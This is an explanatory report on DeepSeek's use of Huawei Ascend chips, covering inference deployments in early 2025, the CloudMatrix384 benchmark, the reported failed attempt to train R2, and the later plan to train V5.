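# DeepSeek's attempts to use Huawei Ascend chips before the V5 training plan

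## Why training a model asks more of a chip than running it

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models and publishes their weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and failed. In November 2026 a Chinese newspaper reported that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Ascend chips had been running finished DeepSeek models since early 2025, but training a model demands more of a chip than running it does.

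DeepSeek would have less use for Ascend if it could freely buy chips from Nvidia, the American company whose hardware most AI developers train on. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has issued several rounds of rules restricting China's access to advanced chips (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). Nvidia responded with weakened versions for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on one of these, the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), reports that Nvidia cut the speed of the links between neighbouring H800s from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the rules. According to the paper, "policy and regulatory constraints" also limited DeepSeek's cluster to just over two thousand chips, though its network design had room for 16,384.

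The rules have changed direction several times since. Washington halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. From January 2026 the Commerce Department reviewed licences for the stronger H200 case by case. In mid-November 2026 it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). A day later Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Both events came about two weeks after the V5 report, so they can't have prompted the plan.

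### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adjusts the model using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

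The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Pre-training therefore took about 96% of the total. Models that learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning use more computing time in post-training, and much of that extra work is inference, because the model has to produce huge numbers of sample answers.

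The distinction matters in news about Chinese chips because "trained on Ascend" can mean either pre-training or post-training. In June 2026, for example, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* on a job that used 1,000 Ascend chips. The job adjusted all of the model's parameters, or weights, but the model had already been pre-trained.

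### One training step

A training run is one continuous job in which many chips together update a single model. It repeats the same step many times, roughly 240,000 for V3.

The step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model. The model predicts each next token, and a formula measures the error in those predictions. V3's full-size batch held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each, or 63 million tokens in all. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the model's layers to compute a gradient for every parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would alter the error. Different chips have processed different text, so they then exchange their gradients over the network and combine them. Finally, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error,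 and the next step starts from the new values.

Zhao and colleagues measured each training step at 19.9 seconds on 2,048 H800s. Forward and backward work running at the same time took about 14 of those seconds, and updating the model's weights took 0.3. Another 2.1 seconds went to what engineers call the bubble, when chips at one end of the chain sit idle waiting for work from the other end.

No chip can start the next step until all have finished the current one. DeepSeek had also split the model, spreading its layers over 16 groups of chips and the contents of most layers over 64 chips in eight servers, so chips depend on one another's results within a step too. A single chip running at half speed can slow the other 2,047 to nearly its own pace. If a chip crashes, the whole job usually stops. The operators replace or bypass the chip, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the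 work done since it was saved.

The odds get worse with size. Suppose each chip fails once in a thousand days, which would be quite respectable for a single machine. A cluster of 2,048 would then suffer about two failures a day, and one of 20,000 would suffer twenty. (The failure rate is invented, but the proportionality is what Zhao and colleagues describe.)

Inference avoids most of these demands. The weights no longer change, so there are no gradients to exchange, and one user's request doesn't depend on another's. An operator can divide its chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the others take over its requests. For V3 on H800s, the smallest such group had 32 chips for reading prompts and 320 for writing answers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes groups of 16 and 160 chips on Huawei's hardware for R1, DeepSeek's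 reasoning model built on the same design as V3. A group of 160 chips is still hard to engineer, but a fault inside it delays some users' requests without damaging the model.

Training also needs far more memory. For each parameter, DeepSeek's method keeps a precise master copy of the weight (4 bytes), a gradient (4 bytes) and two running averages for the optimizer (2 bytes each). That makes 12 bytes per parameter, compared with 1 byte per weight in the compact format V3 can run in. For V3's 671 billion parameters, the totals are about 8 terabytes for training and 0.7 terabytes for the weights when running the model. The training figure excludes the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

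### Stability, interconnect, precision and software

A chip can also fail without crashing. Zhao and colleagues warn of silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong value and the memory's error checks miss it. During inference this might spoil an answer, but in training the wrong value can enter the weights and affect every later step. Engineers sometimes notice only when the error score jumps, and then have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. DeepSeek reported that V3's pre-training, which ran on mature Nvidia hardware that its engineers knew well, needed no such rollback.

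DeepSeek's designs put particular strain on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. V3 is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains 256 small specialist networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A router sends each token to only eight of the 256. This saves computing, because only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, but it also means constantly moving data between chips, since a token's eight experts usually sit on different ones. According to the technical report, communication takes about as long as computation, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method that overlaps the two. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Even so, it dedicated 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to moving data.

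Numerical precision matters because training adds up many tiny changes. FP8, an eight-bit number format, roughly doubles theoretical speed and halves memory use compared with 16-bit formats, but it can lose those changes. In the variant DeepSeek used, the next number after 1 is 1.125, so adding 0.01 to 1 changes nothing. DeepSeek therefore did most of its multiplication in FP8 but kept the master weights and gradients in a 32-bit format. It also ran into a flaw in the H800, which keeps only about 14 bits when summing FP8 products. In one preliminary test, this produced errors of almost 2%. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 elements. In trial runs on smaller models, the error score then stayed within 0.25% of 16-bit training.

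Those workarounds are all software. Each operation in a model needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on a particular type of chip, and training needs kernels for the backward pass as well as the forward one. DeepSeek wrote some of its communication kernels partly in Nvidia's low-level instructions. That code doesn't run on Ascend chips, so a team switching to them has to write and debug a replacement.

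### How much computing a training run takes

A simple rule gives the size of a pre-training run:

computing operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass adds about four more, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the data flowing between layers. The total of six is approximate because it leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. For a conventional model with 405 billion parameters, this rule gives 2,430 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion. For V3, it gives 222 billion, while they count about 250 billion.

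V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2.664 million GPU-hours, spread over 2,048 chips, come to 54 days. Dividing the operations by the total chip-seconds (about 9.6 billion) gives 343 trillion operations per second per chip.

Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, compares that figure with what the chip could do in theory:

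MFU = useful operations per second ÷ theoretical peak operations per second

The H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOPS), a value implied by the speeds and percentages that Zhao and colleagues give. This puts V3's MFU at about 35%. Their fuller count of 250 billion operations per token raises it to 39%, which matches the 38.9% they measured. However, V3 did most of its multiplication in FP8, and its MFU would be under 20% if calculated against the theoretical FP8 peak, which is twice as high.

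The reported total of 2.664 million GPU-hours is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by the technical report's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. The total appears to have been calculated from that rate and, if so, may omit time lost to interruptions. DeepSeek does state that it excludes earlier research and test runs.

### The Ascend 910B and 910C

Two Ascend chips were available to DeepSeek in 2025. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes that Huawei has never published full specifications for the older one, the 910B, and adopts an outside estimate of about 400 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. *Ascend to Science* (2026), by Xue, Yang and colleagues, who work with the chips at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, lists only 295 TFLOPS. Versions with different numbers of active cores might account for part of the gap. Both sources list 64 gigabytes of memory for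 the chip.

According to TrendForce (2025), the 910C entered mass production in early 2025 and combines two 910B chips in one package. The performance figures for this chip agree more closely. TrendForce gives about 800 TFLOPS, the Pengcheng table works out to 758, and Huawei's claim of up to 300,000 TFLOPS for a group of 384 chips implies 781 per chip.

| | Nvidia H800 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
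|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | about 989 | 295 to 400 | 758 to 800 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 64 | 128 |
| Fast links to other chips (GB/s) | 400 | about 392 | about 800 |
| FP8 arithmetic | yes | no | no |

The 910C's link speed is also an inference. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's top executives, put the next generation's links at 2 terabytes per second in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* and said this was 2.5 times the 910C's speed, which implies 0.8 terabytes per second for the 910C.

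On paper, the 910C is about four-fifths as fast as the chip that trained V3, with more memory and faster links. Its clearest weakness is the lack of FP8, which first appears in the Ascend 950. The CloudMatrix384 paper argues that INT8, an eight-bit format for whole numbers, can be about as efficient. But its evidence comes from inference, where the weights are fixed and engineers can check the converted model before anyone uses it.

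The table cannot show utilization. If 2,048 910Cs matched V3's 35% utilization, they could repeat its pre-training in about 70 days. At 20%, they would need about 120 days, and every crash would add to that. Matching 35% would be hard because V3 reached it with the help of FP8.

### CUDA and CANN

Much of that utilization depends on the software between a developer's code and the chip. Nvidia's is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN. Both include a driver that controls the hardware, a runtime that manages memory and launches work, and libraries of ready-made kernels. CANN also connects to PyTorch, the framework in which many researchers write their models. The CloudMatrix384 paper, which presents Huawei's own system, says this makes moving existing work to Ascend "almost friction-free".

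The research group Epoch AI is less optimistic. It calls CANN "far less mature" than CUDA and expects Ascend chips to fall further behind Nvidia's in real use than their specifications suggest. Xue and colleagues found that programmers have to control more explicitly where each calculation runs and how data moves, so efficient code often has to be restructured rather than translated line by line. They were working on scientific simulations, but the difficulty comes from the chip's design. *AMLA* (2025), which describes a kernel for the attention part of language models, explains that the 910C's matrix cores and its general-purpose vector cores have separate memories. Data moving between them has to go through the shared cache or main memory, and a poorly written kernel spends much of its time on these transfers.

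Huawei's Xu said in September 2025 that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek released its models. As part of its response, the company promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of that year. For the compiler, which turns a developer's code into instructions for the chip, it promised only open interfaces.

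## Running V3 and R1 on Ascend in early 2025

Ascend chips could run V3 from its release on December 26, 2024, though not easily. DeepSeek's notes on the model listed Ascend among the supported hardware and linked to instructions from Huawei's developer community. DeepSeek had published the weights only in FP8, which the Ascend chips of the time could not use. It supplied a script to convert them to BF16, a 16-bit format, and the Ascend community adapted the BF16 version to MindIE, Huawei's software for running models.

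The conversion doubled the memory needed for the weights. BestHub's *Deploying DeepSeek R1 on Huawei Ascend 910B* gives their size as about 1.4 terabytes and calls for 32 chips. Compressing the weights back to eight bits helped, but the 671-billion-parameter model was still too large for a standard server with eight 64-gigabyte Ascend chips, which holds only 512 gigabytes. Many developers were still having trouble with the procedure two months after the release, according to Modelers' *DeepSeek在昇腾上的模型部署* (2025), a deployment guide for Ascend users.

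### Gui'an and SiliconFlow

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and demand for its models surged. The most detailed account of Huawei's response comes from a book on Ascend by Fang Xingdong, a dean at Zhejiang University's media college. STAR Market Daily summarized that account in its article on the V5 plan, *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), which appeared on Eastmoney.

According to Fang, Huawei's leaders decided on January 28, the eve of the Lunar New Year, that the company's cloud business should quickly support DeepSeek's models. By January 30, Huawei and DeepSeek had set up and verified more than 3,000 Ascend chips running V3 and R1 at Huawei Cloud's data centre in Gui'an, in southwestern China. Fang adds that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, spent the whole holiday directing the teams that dealt with the traffic.

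STAR Market Daily describes this as the earliest large deployment of DeepSeek's models on Ascend in the public record. It takes the details only from Fang's book, cites no confirmation from either company, and does not specify which Ascend chip the teams used. The three-day timetable is believable if the servers were already in the data centre. That is enough time to install and test software, but hardly enough to deliver and wire up 3,000 new chips.

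The public service that followed is better documented. On February 1, Huawei Cloud announced that it had launched V3 and R1 on its Ascend cloud with SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up that sells access to AI models, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek*. STAR Market Daily dates the launch to January. SiliconFlow had run DeepSeek's previous model, V2, on Nvidia H100s and turned to Ascend for V3 because of cost, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global (2025).

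SiliconFlow charged a discounted price for V3 of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. For R1 it charged 4 and 16 yuan. Jiang reported in *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models in China’s bid for AI autonomy* that, according to Huawei Cloud, performance matched that of DeepSeek models running on "global premium" GPUs. Neither company said which chips the service used, so outsiders could not check the comparison.

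Usage was modest at first. In the week after the launch, SiliconFlow's customers called the two models several million times and generated nearly 10 billion tokens, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarized by the Taiwanese site cnyes. DeepSeek's own service produced 168 billion tokens of output in a single day at the end of February, The Decoder reported. SiliconFlow's daily average in that first week was less than 1% of that figure.

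In his September 2025 speech (Huawei, 2025), Xu said Huawei's AI teams had worked from January to April 30 to make sure inference on the 910B and 910C could keep up with customers' needs.

### DeepSeek's part and Huawei's part

Huawei could offer these models without DeepSeek's help because DeepSeek had published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent put the same models on their own clouds within days. Yicai counted more than 80 companies offering DeepSeek models on Ascend servers, with over 20 more running tests, and said that 70% of the Chinese companies deploying DeepSeek used Ascend. The 70% figure is a share of companies and does not measure how much of the traffic ran on Huawei's chips.

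DeepSeek's own service ran on Nvidia hardware. In late January 2025, a post on X claimed that DeepSeek was running R1 on the 910C, and Wccftech's *DeepSeek R1 Is Reportedly Running Inference On Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chips* repeated the claim. About a month later, DeepSeek published details of its system and stated that all its V3 and R1 inference services ran on H800s. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the passage. Over the 24 hours DeepSeek described, the service used an average of 1,814 H800s, in about 227 servers of eight chips each, and a peak of 2,224. The disclosure doesn't strictly rule out some use of Ascend in January, but the X post was the only evidence for it.

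If Fang's figure is right, the Gui'an installation had more chips than DeepSeek's entire public service used a month later. Fang names DeepSeek as a participant at Gui'an, while Huawei Cloud credited its own staff and SiliconFlow's in its February announcement. DeepSeek's engineers may have given technical advice, but the published summary of the book does not describe their role.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) says that DeepSeek "has historically run its models on 910Cs" by converting them to INT8, but Huawei and SiliconFlow did the best-documented conversion of this kind.

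### The CloudMatrix384 test

Huawei and SiliconFlow engineers described that work in June 2025 in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. CloudMatrix384 is a SuperPoD, Huawei's name for a large group of Ascend chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. It fills 16 racks and contains 384 chips, which the engineers call Ascend 910s and Tom's Hardware identifies as 910Cs. According to Huawei, moving data between servers in the group is less than 3% slower than moving it within a single server.

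The engineers ran R1 on 256 of the chips. They assigned 96, in six groups of 16, to prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt. The other 160 formed a single group for decode, in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. The prefill chips passed their intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, to the decode group so that it didn't have to process the prompt again.

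Each 910C has two processors, so the decode group had 320, and the engineers gave each processor one expert per layer. R1's 256 specialist experts took up 256 processors. Another 32 held copies of the expert that every token uses, and the last 32 held spare copies of specialist experts to relieve the busiest ones. In every layer, each processor ran the attention calculation for the requests assigned to it, sent each token's data to the processors holding the chosen experts, and combined the results.

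With so many small messages crossing the network, delays add up. The engineers wrote kernels that let a chip write directly into another chip's memory, avoiding a transfer engine that is slow to start. They also compressed each token's data to eight bits per value before sending it to the experts, which cut each message from 14 to 7.5 kilobytes.

The decode speed follows from the number of requests each chip handles at once and the time it takes to give each user another token:

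tokens per second per chip = simultaneous requests ÷ seconds per token = 96 ÷ 0.0494 ≈ 1,943

The engineers had set a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, which gives each user about 20 tokens a second. To get under 15 milliseconds, they had to cut the load to eight requests per chip, and output fell to 538 tokens per second.

They compared their results with figures that other teams had published for Nvidia chips:

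| Chip and system | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei and SiliconFlow | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang (open-source serving software) | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's performance profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decode. It was faster than DeepSeek's live service, but a live service faces uneven demand and a benchmark doesn't. It reached 72% of the speed in DeepSeek's profile for prefill and 84% for decode, though that profile may reflect nearly ideal conditions.

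The abstract gives a higher prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second, which is a projection for a system with work spread perfectly across the experts. For the decode figures on both the 910C and the H100, the model drafted one extra token ahead, and the engineers assumed that 70% of the drafts would be usable. However, the H100 had a slightly looser time limit of about 56 milliseconds per token, which favoured Nvidia.

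Huawei based its claim to have overtaken Nvidia on a different measure, tokens per second divided by the chip's theoretical computing speed. On this measure, the 910C scores 1.29 in decode and the H100 scores 1.10. The 910C scores higher because its theoretical speed is lower. The ratios imply an eight-bit peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS, against nearly 2,000 for the H100. Decode speed often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, so a chip with slower arithmetic and comparable memory can score higher without serving more users.

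The engineers also tested whether compression to INT8 had made the model worse. INT8 offers only 256 values, so each block of weights needs a scale that fits its numbers into that range. Without retraining the model, they searched for scales that kept the output of each calculation as close as possible to the original. They left the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

On 16 benchmarks, the compressed R1 scored close to the version DeepSeek sold through its API. It did worse on 11 of them, but never by more than 0.73 percentage points. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition it scored 78.96%, compared with 78.12% for the API version. Differences this small could easily be noise. The accuracy result is the strongest part of the evaluation because the engineers tested both versions themselves under the same conditions, whereas the Nvidia speeds came from other people's tests.

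### Where the 60% figure comes from

Press coverage of the 910C more often repeats a lower number, 60% of an H100's inference performance. The number seems to have first appeared in a late January 2025 post on X by Yuchen Jin, who wrote that the 910C "achieves 60% of the H100's performance from developers [sic] experience", and that hand-written kernels would raise that number. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quoted the post and described Jin as an AI industry figure, but didn't mention a job at DeepSeek.

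The attribution then changed. In *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, Tom's Hardware attributed the same number to "researchers from DeepSeek" and called Jin "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin". TrendForce also described him that way when it summarized a report by the outlet AGI Hunt. In 2026, Tom's Hardware was still citing "earlier DeepSeek testing".

None of these articles gives the details needed to treat the figure as a test result, such as the model, the number of chips, the number format or the time limit per token. The figure is best treated as an informal estimate from unnamed developers, and there is no good evidence that DeepSeek measured it.

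Jin's number, taken as a rough guess, is compatible with Huawei's 90%. Jin was describing the performance developers were getting from the chip in January, and said that better kernels would help. Huawei and SiliconFlow tested the chip after months of kernel work, on hardware with unusually fast links between chips. A customer with ordinary Ascend servers and standard software would probably have seen performance closer to Jin's number.

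### The gap between serving and training

According to the second Tom's Hardware article, Jin also warned that Chinese chips' critical weakness is reliability over long training runs. The early deployments could not settle that question because the chips at Gui'an could serve users in separate groups, whereas training would have needed all of them to work in sync for weeks.

The CloudMatrix384 test was also small by training standards. Its 256 chips were all in one SuperPoD, where the links are fastest. A cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would fill more than five SuperPoDs. Gradients would then have to cross the separate network between SuperPoDs. The test used that network only to transfer prompt data from prefill to decode.

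The compression method does not work for training either, because the engineers chose the INT8 scales once, for weights that were already trained. A team training on the 910C would have to use 16-bit arithmetic or develop a stable way to train in INT8.

A chip's ranking in inference also doesn't predict its ranking in training, which depends more on raw computing speed. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers about three times the inference output of an Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's 2026 chips, but eight to ten times the training output of either the 950DT or the 910C. These estimates come from their own model rather than measurements, but they suggest that the 60% and 90% figures are a poor guide to training speed.

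The developers of MindSpore, Huawei's in-house alternative to PyTorch, published code for training and fine-tuning V3 on Ascend and announced that they supported the process "end-to-end". A full pre-training run needs such code, but the code doesn't show that a large cluster can complete one.

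## The attempt to train R2 on Ascend in 2025

On August 14, 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. According to techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress*, Reuters had reported earlier in the year that DeepSeek planned to release R2 in May and wanted it to write better code and reason in languages other than English. In late May DeepSeek released an update to R1 instead.

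### What the Financial Times reported

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the FT as reporting that DeepSeek "encountered persistent technical issues during its R2 training process using Ascend chips". Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still had no successful training run on Ascend, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025). DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. R2 missed its planned May launch, and competitors gained ground.

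The FT had three unnamed sources for the officials' encouragement, the persistent problems and the return to Nvidia. The claim that these problems caused the delay comes from only one person familiar with the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei*, which calls the failure "a primary factor". Investing.com's *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) calls it the main reason. insideHPC and TrendForce cite an unspecified number of "sources" for the engineers' visit and the lack of a successful run.

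Keeping Ascend for inference was still partly a plan. R2 had no users yet, and DeepSeek was still working with Huawei to get the model running on Ascend, according to TrendForce.

The FT's sources said the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but some later articles put it more strongly. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) says the authorities told the company to use them. None of the coverage identifies the officials or describes any penalty for refusing. Beijing was pressing the industry by August. It had just warned Chinese AI firms to avoid Nvidia's H20 over security and quality concerns, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). In the week of the FT report, China's internet regulator also summoned Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and others to justify their H20 purchases.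 But DeepSeek had begun its attempt before those events, so they don't show what officials told it earlier in the year.

### How much independent support the report has

Dozens of outlets covered the story, but nearly all were repeating the FT. *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025), published by Reuters, summarizes the FT's report in one sentence and credits the newspaper. SiliconANGLE attributes the FT's three anonymous sources to Reuters, which makes it look as if two outlets had reported the story independently.

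The best separate support comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) stated that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. It added that SemiAnalysis had already reported this in its DeepSeek analysis of July 3, six weeks before the FT. That analysis, *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), promised to address rumours of a delayed R2. The September report does not describe its sources, so some of the same people may have spoken to both SemiAnalysis and the FT. Bloomberg also stated later that DeepSeek had tried to train on Huawei chips.

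Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has publicly confirmed the attempt, and the coverage of the FT report includes no denial from either. The claim that an attempt took place is fairly well supported, but the claims about on-site engineers, the lack of any successful run and the link to the May delay depend much more heavily on the FT's sources.

### How the reported weaknesses can stop a run

The FT's sources said Huawei's chips had poor stability, slower links between chips, and software inferior to Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware later presented these as problems DeepSeek had with R2, while The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* attributed them to industry sources talking about Chinese chips in general. The Decoder's reading fits the quoted wording better, since the FT compared the chips with "Nvidia's products" and did not describe particular events at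 DeepSeek.

No engineer's diagnosis of the R2 failure is public. The problems described below can affect any large training run, and DeepSeek may have encountered all, some or none of them.

**Stability.** How much time a run loses to chip failures depends on the average time between failures anywhere in the cluster (M), the time needed to restart (R), and the amount of work between one save and the next (T). If failures strike at random, the average time needed to get from one save to the next is:

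time per saved stretch of work = (M + R) × (e^(T/M) − 1)

The formula ignores the time spent saving and assumes that nothing fails during a restart. Suppose a cluster of 2,048 chips saves every 20 minutes and takes 20 minutes to restart:

| Each chip fails once every | The cluster fails every | Time to finish 20 minutes of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 11.7 hours | 21 minutes |
| 50 days | 35 minutes | 42 minutes |
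| 14 days | 10 minutes | 3.3 hours |

These failure rates are invented, but they show how abruptly a training run can go from slow to unworkable. In the last row, each chip runs for two weeks without trouble, which would be tolerable in a server answering users' requests, but the cluster as a whole rarely runs long enough to reach its next save. Operators can save more often, but each save also takes time because it writes out terabytes of data.

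A chip that computes wrong values without reporting an error can spoil a training run, and can spoil it again if engineers reload an older copy of the model without finding that chip.

If the links between chips are too slow, the chips spend too much of a training run waiting for data, as Epoch AI explains. In V3's training, communication and computation overlapped and took about equally long. For example, if each takes ten seconds and they overlap perfectly, a training step takes ten seconds. If the links run at half that speed, communication takes twenty seconds, and the chips sit idle for half of every step.

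Slow links between chips delay a training run but don't by themselves make it fail. However, a run that takes twice as long will have about twice as many hardware failures. Training software also commonly stops a job when a chip doesn't respond within a set time, so a delay can be mistaken for a failure.

Judging by the chips' specifications, slow links are the least convincing of the three explanations. The 910C's fast links run at about twice the speed of the H800's, and the 910B's roughly match the H800's. If link speed was a problem for R2, the cause was probably something the rated speed doesn't cover, such as the slower network between groups of servers, faulty connections, or software that couldn't use the links' full speed. The FT's sources may also have been comparing Ascend with Nvidia chips that export rules had not slowed down.

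A missing kernel is the easiest software problem to find, because the program stops with an error. An inefficient kernel slows training. A slightly incorrect kernel can do more damage, because a small error in the gradients may go unnoticed in one step but still push the model off course over many thousands of steps. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham list compiler problems and errors in low-precision calculations among the things that can interrupt training.

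To find such an error, engineers can run the same text through the model on Nvidia and Ascend chips and compare the results layer by layer. They then have to judge which differences come from an error, because two chips that both work correctly can produce slightly different results by adding numbers in a different order.

DeepSeek had a lot of code to replace before it could train on Ascend. Its models were heavily tuned for Nvidia hardware, according to The Information, as summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage*. It also could not simply reuse V3's FP8 training method on a 910B or 910C. On either chip, its engineers would have had to change the number format, the kernels and the hardware at the same time.

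These weaknesses also make one another harder to diagnose. If the error score suddenly rises, the cause might be a bad chip, a corrupted message, a faulty kernel or a poor choice of training settings. DeepSeek could rule out some of these quickly on hardware it knew well. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described Huawei's difficulties to the FT as "growing pains" and expected the company to overcome them. He was speaking about Ascend in general and did not claim to know what had gone wrong with R2.

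### Other explanations for the delay

Seven weeks before the FT report, the technology news site The Information gave a different reason for R2's delay. Two people familiar with the situation said that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. The company's engineers had spent several months refining R2 and would continue until Liang approved a release. The summaries of The Information's article did not mention Huawei.

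The Information also reported a shortage of Nvidia chips, but outlets retelling the story described its effects differently. According to techpartner.news, employees of Chinese cloud companies said the shortage could make it hard for customers to adopt R2 quickly after its release. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek's newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025) reported that DeepSeek itself lacked the chips to improve R2. TechNode (2025) likewise reported that export restrictions on the H20 had delayed R2's development.

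The original claim about adoption is easier to believe. The US government had halted H20 exports in April, and many companies ran R1 on that chip, so a popular new model would have increased demand for hardware they couldn't buy. Zhou and colleagues argued in July that export controls had hurt China's ability to serve models much more than its ability to train them, citing useful new models from Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Rednote.

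DeepSeek may also have had enough older Nvidia chips to train R2. Tom's Hardware reported in June that DeepSeek had used 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips for R1 (30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s). That figure is more plausible as an estimate of all the chips available to DeepSeek through its investor, High-Flyer, than as the size of one training cluster, since DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s. If the estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek had access to almost five times as many H800s as it used to pre-train V3. But it could not have used all its chips for R2, because it also needed some for its public service and for experiments.

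Patel and colleagues put more weight on the controls, arguing that without them China would have had enough computing capacity for R2 and V4 to be out by September 2025. Their argument covers both Nvidia's exports and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that Ascend chips need. The controls limited Huawei's supply of this memory and so reduced the number of Ascend chips it could make.

The chip shortage and the Ascend attempt could easily have made each other worse. With plenty of Nvidia chips, DeepSeek would have had less reason to try Ascend and could have switched back quickly when the attempt failed. If it gave up on Ascend between April and July, when Nvidia could not ship H20s to China, it would have had to find capacity for R2 on chips it already had or could rent.

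Liang's dissatisfaction is also consistent with the FT's account. According to SiliconANGLE, the FT itself reported that Liang had told employees R2's progress was disappointing and that he wanted more time to improve the model. His dissatisfaction explains why DeepSeek held R2 back, but not why the model fell short. Time lost on Ascend could be part of the reason, as could a training method that produced a weaker model than Liang had hoped for.

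If Liang was judging R2's performance in June, as The Information reported, some version of the model already existed. DeepSeek is therefore unlikely to have spent the whole first half of the year waiting for Ascend to produce its first usable R2. It may have trained a version on Nvidia chips by then, or Liang may have been judging an early or smaller one. Tom's Hardware noted in both June and August that nobody outside the company knew whether DeepSeek had finished pre-training R2.

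Slow data labelling is a more independent cause of the delay. Labelling means preparing the examples and judgments used in post-training, such as by having people write good answers or mark which of two answers is better. According to the summary in KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025), the FT reported that this work took longer than planned and added to the delay. The Register's version, excerpted in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, also mentions it.

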